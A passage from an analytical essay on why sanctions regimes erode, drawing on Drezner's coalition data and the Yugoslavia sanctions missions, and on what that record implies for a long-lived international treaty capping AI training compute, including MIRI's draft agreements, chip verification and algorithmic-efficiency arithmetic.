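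The first analysis, of 56 episodes, found that coercion was effective 13% of the time, constraint 42% and signalling 43%. Biersteker and van Bergeijk give later figures of 10% for coercion and 27% each for constraint and signalling. The later figures are a better guide because the Consortium had called its first results preliminary. In both sets, sanctions constrained targets about three times as often as they coerced them.

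These rates describe sanctions combined with other measures, because the UN did not use sanctions alone in any of the 56 episodes. Of the cases in the table, the sample includes Libya, North Korea and Iran but leaves out the embargo on Iraq and every case outside the UN.

The Consortium found that evasion continued even under relatively effective sanctions, through third countries, front companies and reflagged ships. New powers to inspect and seize cargo made an important difference to what targets could obtain. Arms embargoes, the UN's most common measure, were among the least effective when the Council used them without sanctions on individuals or commodities.

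### Why informal coalitions do worse

Statistical tests in the 1990s found either no link or a negative one between how many countries joined sanctions and how well the sanctions worked, though wider participation should help. Drezner (2000) tried to explain this in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*. His main test used 110 sanctions cases from 1914 to 1990, excluding disputes that regular military force had ended. He rated cooperation from 1 (none) to 4 (significant) and recorded whether an international organisation had called for the sanctions or enforced them. Only ten of the 110 cases had significant cooperation, and 61 had none.

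He first tested whether coalitions fail because they form around the hardest disputes, or because their members agree on demands too rigid for the target to accept. Neither explanation found much support. Whether an organisation backed the sanctions made a clear difference. The part of his equation that concerns the size of the target's concessions is

−0.594C − 1.396I + 0.915CI

where C is the level of cooperation, and I is 1 if an organisation supported the sanctions and 0 if none did. The equation for whether the sanctions succeeded has the same form, with slightly different numbers. Working out both for three situations gives these scores. Only the differences between rows matter, and a higher score is better for the sponsor.

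| Situation | Concessions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| A state acting alone | −0.59 | −0.56 |
| Significant cooperation, no organisation | −2.38 | −2.23 |
| Significant cooperation, with an organisation | −0.11 | −0.39 |

Broad informal coalitions do much worse than a single state. Coalitions backed by an organisation do slightly better, but this second comparison is uncertain because Drezner's estimate of the organisation's own effect (−1.396) is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Only 24 of the relevant episodes had an organisation's support. His claim that organised sanctions beat unilateral ones therefore has much weaker evidence behind it than his warning about informal coalitions.

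Informal coalitions hurt their targets nearly as much as organised ones but got less in return. Significant cooperation without an organisation cost the target 3.3% of its national product on average, compared with 3.7% with an organisation and only about 1% when a state acted alone. Smuggling therefore does not explain why informal coalitions failed. Drezner attributes their failure to backsliding, in which governments join the sanctions and later openly abandon them. A target that expects this has a reason to wait.

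He illustrates this with the American grain embargo that followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The main grain exporters promised not to exploit the embargo. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina withdrew its promise. Australia and then Canada increased their sales, and in 1980 the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes. President Reagan ended the embargo three months after taking office.

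Drezner argues that an organisation prevents backsliding by paying wavering states, assuring each member that the others are still taking part, and giving governments an excuse to resist pressure from their exporters. He cites payments to Jordan and Turkey during the Iraq embargo, but Jordan is a poor example because American aid kept it friendly without making it comply.

His argument about reassurance fits the cases better. Few governments openly renounced UN sanctions before the OAU did so in 1998, though many quietly broke them. Drezner's measure of cooperation records what states promised at the start, so it can't show these quiet violations. His data also end long before Russia's vetoes showed that a powerful member can use an organisation's own rules to end its monitoring.

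Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) examines how sponsors win other states' support. According to Drezner, she found that this takes considerable money and diplomacy, and that each state gains more from taking part when more of the others do. But a larger coalition can also make defecting more profitable, because defectors can charge higher prices, as in the earlier Cournot example. The grain embargo began to unravel when one exporter sold at the higher price, which gave the others less reason to stay.

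In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), a study of American sanctions since the Second World War, Bryan Early attributes many failures to third countries that trade heavily with the target or give it aid. He found that close American allies were often among the worst offenders. The waivers for Jordan and Turkey suggest that this is partly because a sponsor hesitates to punish a government it needs for something else.

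### How sanctions change trade over time

Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), in *From Imposition to Lifting*, measured trade rather than concessions. They combined the Global Sanctions Data Base, which records sanctions since 1950, with trade figures for 260 countries up to 2019. They then tested whether trade between a sponsor and its target fell by more than trade between other pairs of countries, after allowing for each country's total trade in a given year and lasting features of each pair, such as distance.

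Earlier studies using similar models often compared newly sanctioned country pairs partly with pairs whose trade was still reacting to sanctions that had started earlier or had already ended. Kwon and colleagues corrected this flaw and found that complete trade sanctions cut trade between sponsor and target by 58% on average, about 50% more than a traditional model estimates. Dai, Felbermayr and colleagues (2021), in *Timing the Impact of Sanctions on Trade*, had also found a large fall in trade while sanctions were in place.

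Once sanctions end, their average effect on trade is close to zero, but the effect varies with how long they lasted. Trade rose above its old level after sanctions of six years or less, while it showed little sign of recovering after longer ones. One explanation is that both sides find other partners during long sanctions. If so, each further year of enforcement puts less pressure on the target, which reduces the benefit (B) in the earlier inequality. But countries that sanction each other for decades also tend to be more hostile, and hostility alone could keep trade low.

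Kwon and colleagues also found that trade generally fell more in disputes where the sanctions failed politically, so lost trade is a poor sign of success. Trade also fell more between countries that share a border, but official trade figures leave out most smuggling, so this finding does not show that neighbours smuggle less. The 58% figure also does not cover the target's trade with third states, where erosion most often began in the eight cases.

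### Why long sanctions look less successful

About 40% of the sanctions that changed a target's behaviour did so in their first year, according to Biersteker and van Bergeijk, while more than 60% of the failures lasted over three years. They explain this by the target's economy adjusting, as workers and investment move out of the industries that lost their markets. Once the economy starts growing again, they argue, people in the target country come to believe the worst is over.

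Targets do adjust, but the same pattern would appear even if none of them did. Suppose sponsors sanction 100 targets. Forty are "easy", each with a 50% chance of conceding in any given year, and 60 are "hard", each with a 5% chance. These chances never change.

| Year | Easy targets left | Hard targets left | Concessions that year | Share conceding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 23 | 23% |
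| 2 | 20 | 57 | 13 | 17% |
| 3 | 10 | 54 | 8 | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 51 | 5 | 9% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 49 | 4 | 7% |

The success rate falls by more than two-thirds, although no sanction weakens, because the easy targets concede and leave the sample. Almost all the targets that remain in the later years are hard ones. About 44% of the successes in these five years come in the first year, which is close to the real figure. The timing of success therefore cannot show how much targets adjust or how much enforcers tire.

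A government that fears sanctions may give in to the threat before any are imposed, so sponsors end up imposing them mostly on governments that had already decided to resist. Biersteker and van Bergeijk consider threats more effective than the sanctions themselves.

The eight cases are unusually long. Sanctions in the Global Sanctions Data Base last about five and a half years on average, and 70% of the episodes in Drezner's data lasted less than five years. The Libya sanctions, the shortest completed regime in the table, were suspended after seven years and ended after eleven. These cases cannot show that length makes sanctions fail, because a stubborn target makes sanctions both last longer and more likely to fail.

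They are better evidence of erosion, which shows up as a change within one regime. Rhodesia's asbestos exports recovered while the same government was in power and the UN rules were getting stricter, so the recovery did not come from easy targets dropping out. But the eight cases are also biased, because each had to show some weakening to be included. The sanctions on Yugoslavia, which a group of states enforced with unusual effort, offer a comparison.

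### Yugoslavia and the Sanctions Assistance Missions

By the spring of 1992 Yugoslavia had shrunk to Serbia and Montenegro, and its government was supporting the Bosnian Serbs in the war in Bosnia. On 30 May the Security Council banned nearly all trade with it, exempting food and medical supplies. Trade across its borders remained brisk, and six months later the Council acknowledged that the sanctions were ineffective, according to Drezner.

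Yugoslavia's neighbours had asked for help enforcing the sanctions, and in August 1992 a peace conference in London agreed to provide it. American and European customs officers first visited the borders to find out what the national services lacked. In October the first three Sanctions Assistance Missions began work in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. Somavia's *Letter Dated 24 September 1996 from the Chairman* (1996) contains a detailed account, written after the war by people involved in the sanctions.

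The missions consisted of foreign customs officers who advised the host country's customs service on enforcement. By March 1993 they were also working in Croatia, Ukraine and Macedonia (Hansard (1993)), and later in Albania. A communications centre in Brussels linked the missions with national authorities, followed up suspected violations and reported to the UN sanctions committee. In March 1995 it had 26 staff, ten from the European Commission and the rest from nine governments. From February 1993 a sanctions coordinator dealt with governments directly when enforcement needed a political decision.

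The sponsors also closed gaps in the rules. In November 1992 the Council banned sending certain goods through Yugoslavia without specific permission, because cargo supposedly bound for another country could stay in Yugoslavia. It also told states to treat any ship under Yugoslav control as Yugoslav, whatever flag it flew. In April 1993 it decided to freeze Yugoslav funds abroad and further restricted traffic on the Danube. By June eight boats were patrolling the river, and NATO and the Western European Union, a defence organisation, were running a naval operation in the Adriatic.

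The missions needed few people. Britain had only four customs officers on them until May 1993, when it decided to send fifteen (Hansard). It had also offered £100,000 for communications and other equipment on the Danube. National authorities did much of the work. Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, Germany, Greece, Malta and Turkey investigated alleged violations, according to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe.

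Somavia's letter calls the sanctions "remarkably effective" and says they may have been the main reason Belgrade accepted the Dayton peace agreement in November 1995. That is the judgment of officials who had run the sanctions. NATO's bombing and the Bosnian Serbs' military losses that year also pushed Belgrade towards a settlement. Drezner cites a press report from the same month that more than a thousand loaded trucks crossed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week. Oil and other strategic goods were still getting through.

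The Yugoslavia sanctions therefore eroded too, and almost at once, but unlike in most of the eight cases, the sponsors began repairing them within five months. Nobody proposed border checks for all of Iraq's neighbours until 2001, when those countries already had an established trade to protect. Officers arrived on Yugoslavia's borders before smuggling had become as valuable to the governments concerned.

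The missions made enforcement cheaper for the neighbours (P in the inequality) and detection more likely (q), but did not compensate them for lost trade (T). Political ties probably offset some of that loss, since Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania wanted closer relations with the European Community, whose Commission hosted the Brussels centre. In April 1993 Bulgaria's parliament declared its full support for the tighter sanctions.

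The full trade sanctions on Yugoslavia lasted only three and a half years. That cannot be the whole reason they held up, since oil was reaching Rhodesia and Jordan was buying from Iraq within a year or so of the embargoes on those countries, and no comparable effort followed. But CoCom was about four years old when its members first made large cuts to its list, and the Libya sanctions were about the same age when Libya flew its aircraft to Jeddah. The Council suspended most of the Yugoslavia sanctions before they were that old. The missions began closing in October 1996, when the sanctions ended (UIA's *Sanction Assistance Missions (SAMs)*), so they never had to keep the neighbours' cooperation for ten or twenty years.

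## What the record implies for a long-lived treaty on AI compute

At the end of November 2026, no treaty restricted AI compute, and the United States and China were not known to be negotiating one. They were discussing AI more generally. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls their September talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that days later they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.

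After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but nobody has said what these will contain or when talks will start (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders also wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks mentions this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

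The United States has also gathered a coalition on AI supply chains. In November it and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, promised to cooperate against the smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, are not among the ten.

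American politics is a large obstacle to anything stricter. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a defined target, there is always a reason to extend the lead first. But political positions can change. Trump had insisted that regulation would help China win, yet he announced the guardrails while growing technology outages at home were causing him political trouble.

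### The main drafts

The most detailed proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would hold AI at roughly its current abilities until researchers know how to control more capable AI, which could take decades.

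The agreement limits the computation used for training, the process that sets a model's internal values, and measures it in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The cap is low enough that between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded it by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

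Governments would have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared sites and register them, with serial numbers where available. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give the inspection body two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could remove chips from the register and keep them.

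A second MIRI text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, has nearly the same technical limits as the 2025 agreement but a different governing body. The 2025 agreement has an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, that decides by consensus. The online draft has a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. Most of its decisions need only a majority, and no member has a veto.

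Both texts let the head of the inspection body change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so in the 2025 agreement either great power could undo it by withholding consent.

The online draft lets the council respond to violations by ordering extra monitoring, requiring a state to give up hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending "protective actions". These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The treaty has no end date. A state can withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must surrender or disable its large chip clusters in that time. The other states may still use force if it then tries to build superintelligence.

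Two other proposals are simpler. An earlier draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil also relies on a global compute cap, and adds emergency response plans and whistleblower protection. The conditional AI safety treaty that Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025 allows training above its compute threshold under supervision. Auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

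Governments would give up much less under the conditional treaty, so they would have less reason to stop enforcing it. But "unacceptable risk" is a judgement rather than something an inspector can count, like FLOP, and a government that wanted to protect its own company could dispute that judgement for months.

### Verifying how the chips are used

Inspectors would have to find the chips that exist, follow each new one from the factory, and check what all of them are doing. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on the development of advanced AI. The difficulty of doing this depends mostly on the number of chips.

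Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services would easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s from its size and electricity use, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Enforcing their limit of 16 would therefore rely on sales records, police work and informers as well as satellites.

At a declared site, inspectors would need to distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model. With the methods of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than inference, so a data centre with only slow cables could answer users' questions but not train a large new model. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. Mechanisms built into the chips might eventually replace some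 of the inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect a robust version to take two to five years to develop.

Inference is harder to police than training. In August 2025, existing models were judged not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Every more capable model that companies release before a treaty takes effect weakens that assumption. If it proved wrong, inspectors would have to monitor what models do as well as how developers train them.

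The veto in the 2025 agreement strengthens control over declared sites but weakens it over undeclared ones. A training run of more than 10²² FLOP needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so either government can stop it. Either government can also block a challenge inspection, which sends inspectors to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, because both must consent. The consensus rule in the Iraq committee similarly let any member block legal contracts and inquiries into smuggling.

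The agreement would partly guard against obstruction by having the United States and China each run their own verification effort and requiring the inspection body to give both of them everything it learned. If China blocked an inspection of a Chinese site, the United States would still have its satellites, its informers and the chip register. After Russia closed the North Korea panel, eleven governments had to build a similar system from scratch. But the other members would have to rely on what the United States and China chose to tell them.

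### How a treaty differs from sanctions

A party to a treaty accepts limits in return for limits on its rivals, whereas a sanctioned government has not consented to its restrictions and gains nothing when they work. In the earlier inequality, a government kept enforcing while its share of the benefit (s × B) exceeded its lost trade and policing costs (T + P). If China and the United States both fear superintelligence, each benefits directly from the other's compliance, so s is large for both.

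AI chips also have far fewer suppliers than oil or chrome. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Rhodesia could turn down Esso's offer of cheap oil because it had other suppliers, but a country without access to TSMC has few alternatives today.

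This advantage may not last for decades. China already makes some AI chips, and any state outside the treaty would have a strong reason to build its own industry. The Soviet Union did something similar when it expanded its production of steel pipe after the 1962 embargo. The 2025 agreement restricts research into better chips and chip factories for this reason, but that restriction would bind only the agreement's members.

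The best evidence that a treaty could last comes from nuclear and chemical inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957 and monitors more than 700 declared facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. The agency uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. Its members have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. By contrast, of the regimes in this comparison that have ended, only CoCom lasted longer than fourteen years.

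The Security Council does not have to renew these agencies' mandates every year. Their inspections are also routine. Russia could object to a letter that singled out Syria, whereas the nuclear agency's inspectors visit countries such as Japan and Canada. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also promises members access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for admitting inspectors. MIRI's drafts copy this incentive by letting only members own large numbers of AI chips.

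But institutions can survive for a long time without stopping the states that matter most. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, left and built them too. The agency cannot confirm where Iran's highly enriched uranium is. Four new nuclear powers in more than half a century is arguably a good result for that treaty, but MIRI would regard even one superintelligence, built by anyone, as a catastrophe. Its paper says that its precedents show such measures are possible, not that they would work.

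### Where a treaty would resemble sanctions

Under most UN sanctions, the sponsors lost little trade and the target's neighbours lost a lot. A compute treaty would reverse this. The largest costs would fall on the United States and China, because they have the largest AI industries. They are also the two countries that nobody else can easily punish, so F, the cost of being caught, would be lowest for the governments with the highest T. The United States has already loosened its own chip controls several times since 2022, even though those controls cost it only some foreign sales. A cap would stop its companies from training new models at home.

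The two powers would therefore have to police each other. The closest precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles. It allowed inspections at designated sites for thirteen years, including continuous checks on large vehicles leaving some factories. The treaty had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, long after the inspections had ended, citing Russian violations. Rivals can police each other for decades, but the arrangement may fail once each side has only its own intelligence as evidence of violations.

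Under the 2025 agreement, either council member could also refuse a challenge inspection to protect one of its allies, as the United States protected Jordan. It would not have to explain the refusal to Congress or anyone else.

States that refused to join would face restrictions much like the sanctions in the earlier cases. The 2025 agreement presumes that members will deny them AI chips and the machines to make them, and it mentions economic sanctions as a way to persuade reluctant governments. At first, it would let outsiders rent computing power from members under monitoring. The same problems would follow, including evasion through transit countries and front companies, and rising profits for the remaining sellers as others drop out.

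Support for a compute treaty would also be harder to renew, because the treaty would guard against something that has never happened. Sanctions enforcement usually recovered after a shock, such as a nuclear test or the exposure of Toshiba Machine. If a compute treaty succeeded, its supporters would have no superintelligence to cite as evidence of the danger, and after ten quiet years a finance minister might reasonably ask what the country was getting for its money. Smaller accidents could renew support, but if the treaty prevented those too, its supporters would have to rely on argument alone.

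### One training run, five years apart

Suppose a developer wants to carry out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's cap. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in theory and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one chip performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations in a year. The run therefore needs

10²⁶ ÷ (1.26 × 10²²) ≈ 7,900 chips

working for a year. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the same capability would need fewer chips every year. The costs below use the 2025 price of about $31,000 per chip and leave out electricity, buildings and staff.

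| Years from now | FLOP needed | Chips for a year | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 7,900 | $250 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2,600 | $83 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 880 | $28 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 290 | $9 million |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 98 | $3 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 33 | $1 million |

At the start, the project fills a data centre that intelligence services would have a fair chance of finding. Five years later, it fits into five ordinary eight-chip servers. By then the run takes 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the treaty's size limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, though it would still need approval. But before the end of the sixth year, a single cluster of 16 chips, which the treaty leaves unmonitored, could complete the run in a year.

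The rate of three is very uncertain. Recent estimates run from 1, which means no improvement, to 50. After five years, the developer would still need about 1,000 chips at a rate of 1.5, but less than a tenth of one chip at a rate of 10. At 50, it would need about 160 chips after one year and three after two, though it is hard to believe that such a pace could last. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

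A ban on research into more efficient training might slow this. If it reduced the yearly factor from 3 to 1.3, the developer would still need about 2,100 chips after five years, and the number would take about 21 years to fall to 33. MIRI's drafts include such a ban, and the example shows why a compute cap depends on one. But research is harder to inspect than chips. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, whom governments could interview and keep track of, but concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers might work on a new approach unnoticed. A leaked idea is also available to everyone, unlike a smuggled chip.

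About 14% of Iraq's oil income during the Oil-for-Food Programme escaped UN control, but the ban on its weapons still held. A compute treaty could not tolerate a leak of that size. In the autumn of 2026, 600,000 H200s, each with about the same processing power as an H100, were reported in Hong Kong. If 14% of a stock that large went missing, those chips could complete ten runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Completing one run in a year would take 1.3% of the stock now and, at the historical rate of progress, one chip in 18,000 after five years.

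Late enforcement would also achieve less against chip smuggling than against oil smuggling. Iraq had to keep smuggling oil to keep earning, so every interrupted route reduced its income. A developer needs its chips only until the training run ends, after which it can copy the model onto any number of drives. Catching the smuggler a year later would not take the model away, just as later seizures of missile parts have not deprived North Korea of its bomb design.

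Some leakage would still be tolerable. If 7,900 chips leaked in lots of 16, they would be spread over about 500 places and of little use to anyone who could not connect them. If the treaty's purpose is to gain time for safety research, it might be worth having even if it fails after fifteen years. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, but a cap set far below that level would leave room for mistakes in the early years. That margin shrinks every year that training becomes more efficient, so the treaty would need stricter enforcement in its second decade than in its first. Enforcement of most of the sanctions in this comparison weakened over time.

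### Design choices and their price

Each kind of erosion in the earlier cases suggests a rule that might have prevented or slowed it. MIRI's two texts contain some of these rules.

| Erosion | Design choice | 2025 agreement | Online draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring lapses or a member blocks it | Permanent inspectors, no veto | Permanent body, but the United States and China can each block it | Permanent body, decisions mostly by majority |
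| States that lose trade stop complying | Compensation | Benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure | Access to chips |
| Limits fall behind the technology | Scheduled revision | Revision at any time if both powers agree | Revision by majority, with a review every three years |
| Exemptions multiply quietly | Published exemptions | Exemptions, with no duty to publish in the training article | The same, by a two-thirds vote |
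| Known breaches go unpunished | Graduated penalties | Diplomacy and sanctions first, then stronger measures | A list of penalties, up to military force |
| Restrictions have no agreed end | Defined exit | Suggested conditions for lifting them | Unlimited duration, twelve months' notice to withdraw |

**Monitoring.** A permanent inspection body can still run out of money or leaders. Under the 2025 agreement, only council members pay for it, and the United States and China must agree on its budget and director. The North Korea panel's budget cuts and the committee chairs left vacant in 2026 show how members could use that power. A rule keeping the last budget and director in place until members agree on new ones would remove much of this leverage.

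The MIRI agreement cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as the source of its challenge inspections, but the two handle the veto differently. Under the convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. Snapback worked against Iran because it reversed the default in the same way. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, though, so a good rule may go unused if governments are reluctant to accuse each other. Under such a rule, rivals could also use inspections to look at military secrets. The United States and China might therefore refuse to join, and without them there would be little to enforce.

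Under the online draft, a developer can go ahead with a planned training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if the inspection body does not respond to a report of it within 30 days. The body can extend the deadline, but only if it has staff available to do so. Unfilled posts, which led to fewer reports from UN panels, would therefore allow more training runs to proceed by default.

**Compensation.** Payments to reluctant states can be small compared with the value of the enforcement they preserve. The port state in the earlier example stopped enforcing over a gap of $5 million a year, so a payment slightly above that would have preserved enforcement worth $500 million to the group. Likely recipients under a compute treaty include countries such as Malaysia that have built data centres for foreign customers. Unlike American aid to Jordan, the payments should depend on inspectors confirming that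 a state is enforcing the rules. Even then, governments would learn that they can profit from threatening to leave, as Hungary learned each time the EU had to renew its sanctions on Russia.

**Scheduled revision.** If reviews took place every three years, the technology would become 27 times more efficient between them at the historical rate. To hold capabilities steady, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. Both MIRI texts require a vote to make a lower cap last, so a deadlock would leave the old cap in place while it allowed greater and greater capabilities. A unanimity rule like CoCom's, which kept controls strict when members disagreed, would let these controls weaken.

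A treaty could instead lower the cap every year unless the council voted to keep it. None of the drafts described here appears to do this. If algorithmic progress slowed, the schedule would ban harmless work, and the industries it hurt would lobby for a pause. The limit of 16 unmonitored chips would also have to fall to one after about two and a half years, and then to a fraction of a chip. Enforcing that would mean inspecting people's own computers, which MIRI considers morally undesirable. A schedule can therefore support a reasonably effective research ban but cannot replace one.

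Both MIRI texts allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, and different verification for sensitive sites. These provisions are sensible, but a government that wanted to hide a project would put it under one of them. The dispute over what the Iraq committee meant when it "took note" of Jordan's oil imports shows why exemptions need to be explicit. A public list could state who holds each exemption, how much computing power it covers and when it ends, without describing the work. Armed forces would object even to that, and a government that could not get a secret exemption might not declare the site.

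**Graduated penalties.** Very heavy penalties tend to go unused, as did the aid cut-offs that American law threatened for Jordan and CoCom's members. The online draft lists penalties ranging from extra monitoring to air strikes but does not match them to breaches, so the council would have to negotiate every case. Fixing the first few steps in advance, such as more inspections when a state submits its register late and a halt in chip deliveries when it fails to declare a cluster, would make small penalties routine, though a rich state might decide that a breach was worth the penalty.

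Such escalating penalties could not go far against the United States or China. If one of them cheats, the strongest response available to the other is to resume training itself, which would end the treaty. A government that wanted to keep the treaty would hesitate to do that over a small breach, and the cheating side would know it. The online draft also includes a request that members not treat protective actions as provocations, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to comply after a strike on one of its data centres.

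MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions are less definite than those the Security Council set for Libya in 1998. They include a multi-year record of solving AI control problems and an established consensus that the methods work. A government that wanted to resume training would say these conditions had been met, another would deny it, and the Iran case shows how long such a dispute can last. Naming the judges and tests in advance would help, but developers would then work towards passing the tests, which might not make their systems safe. The conditional treaty avoids part of this problem because a developer that satisfies the auditors can proceed without a decision to lift the restrictions for everyone.

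Withdrawal by a single state is harder to manage. Under the online draft, a departing government is supposed to disable its chips during its year of notice, but a government that leaves to train a larger model will want to keep them. In that case, the clause gives the remaining members a year's warning at most. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes a year on 7,900 chips and six months on 16,000.
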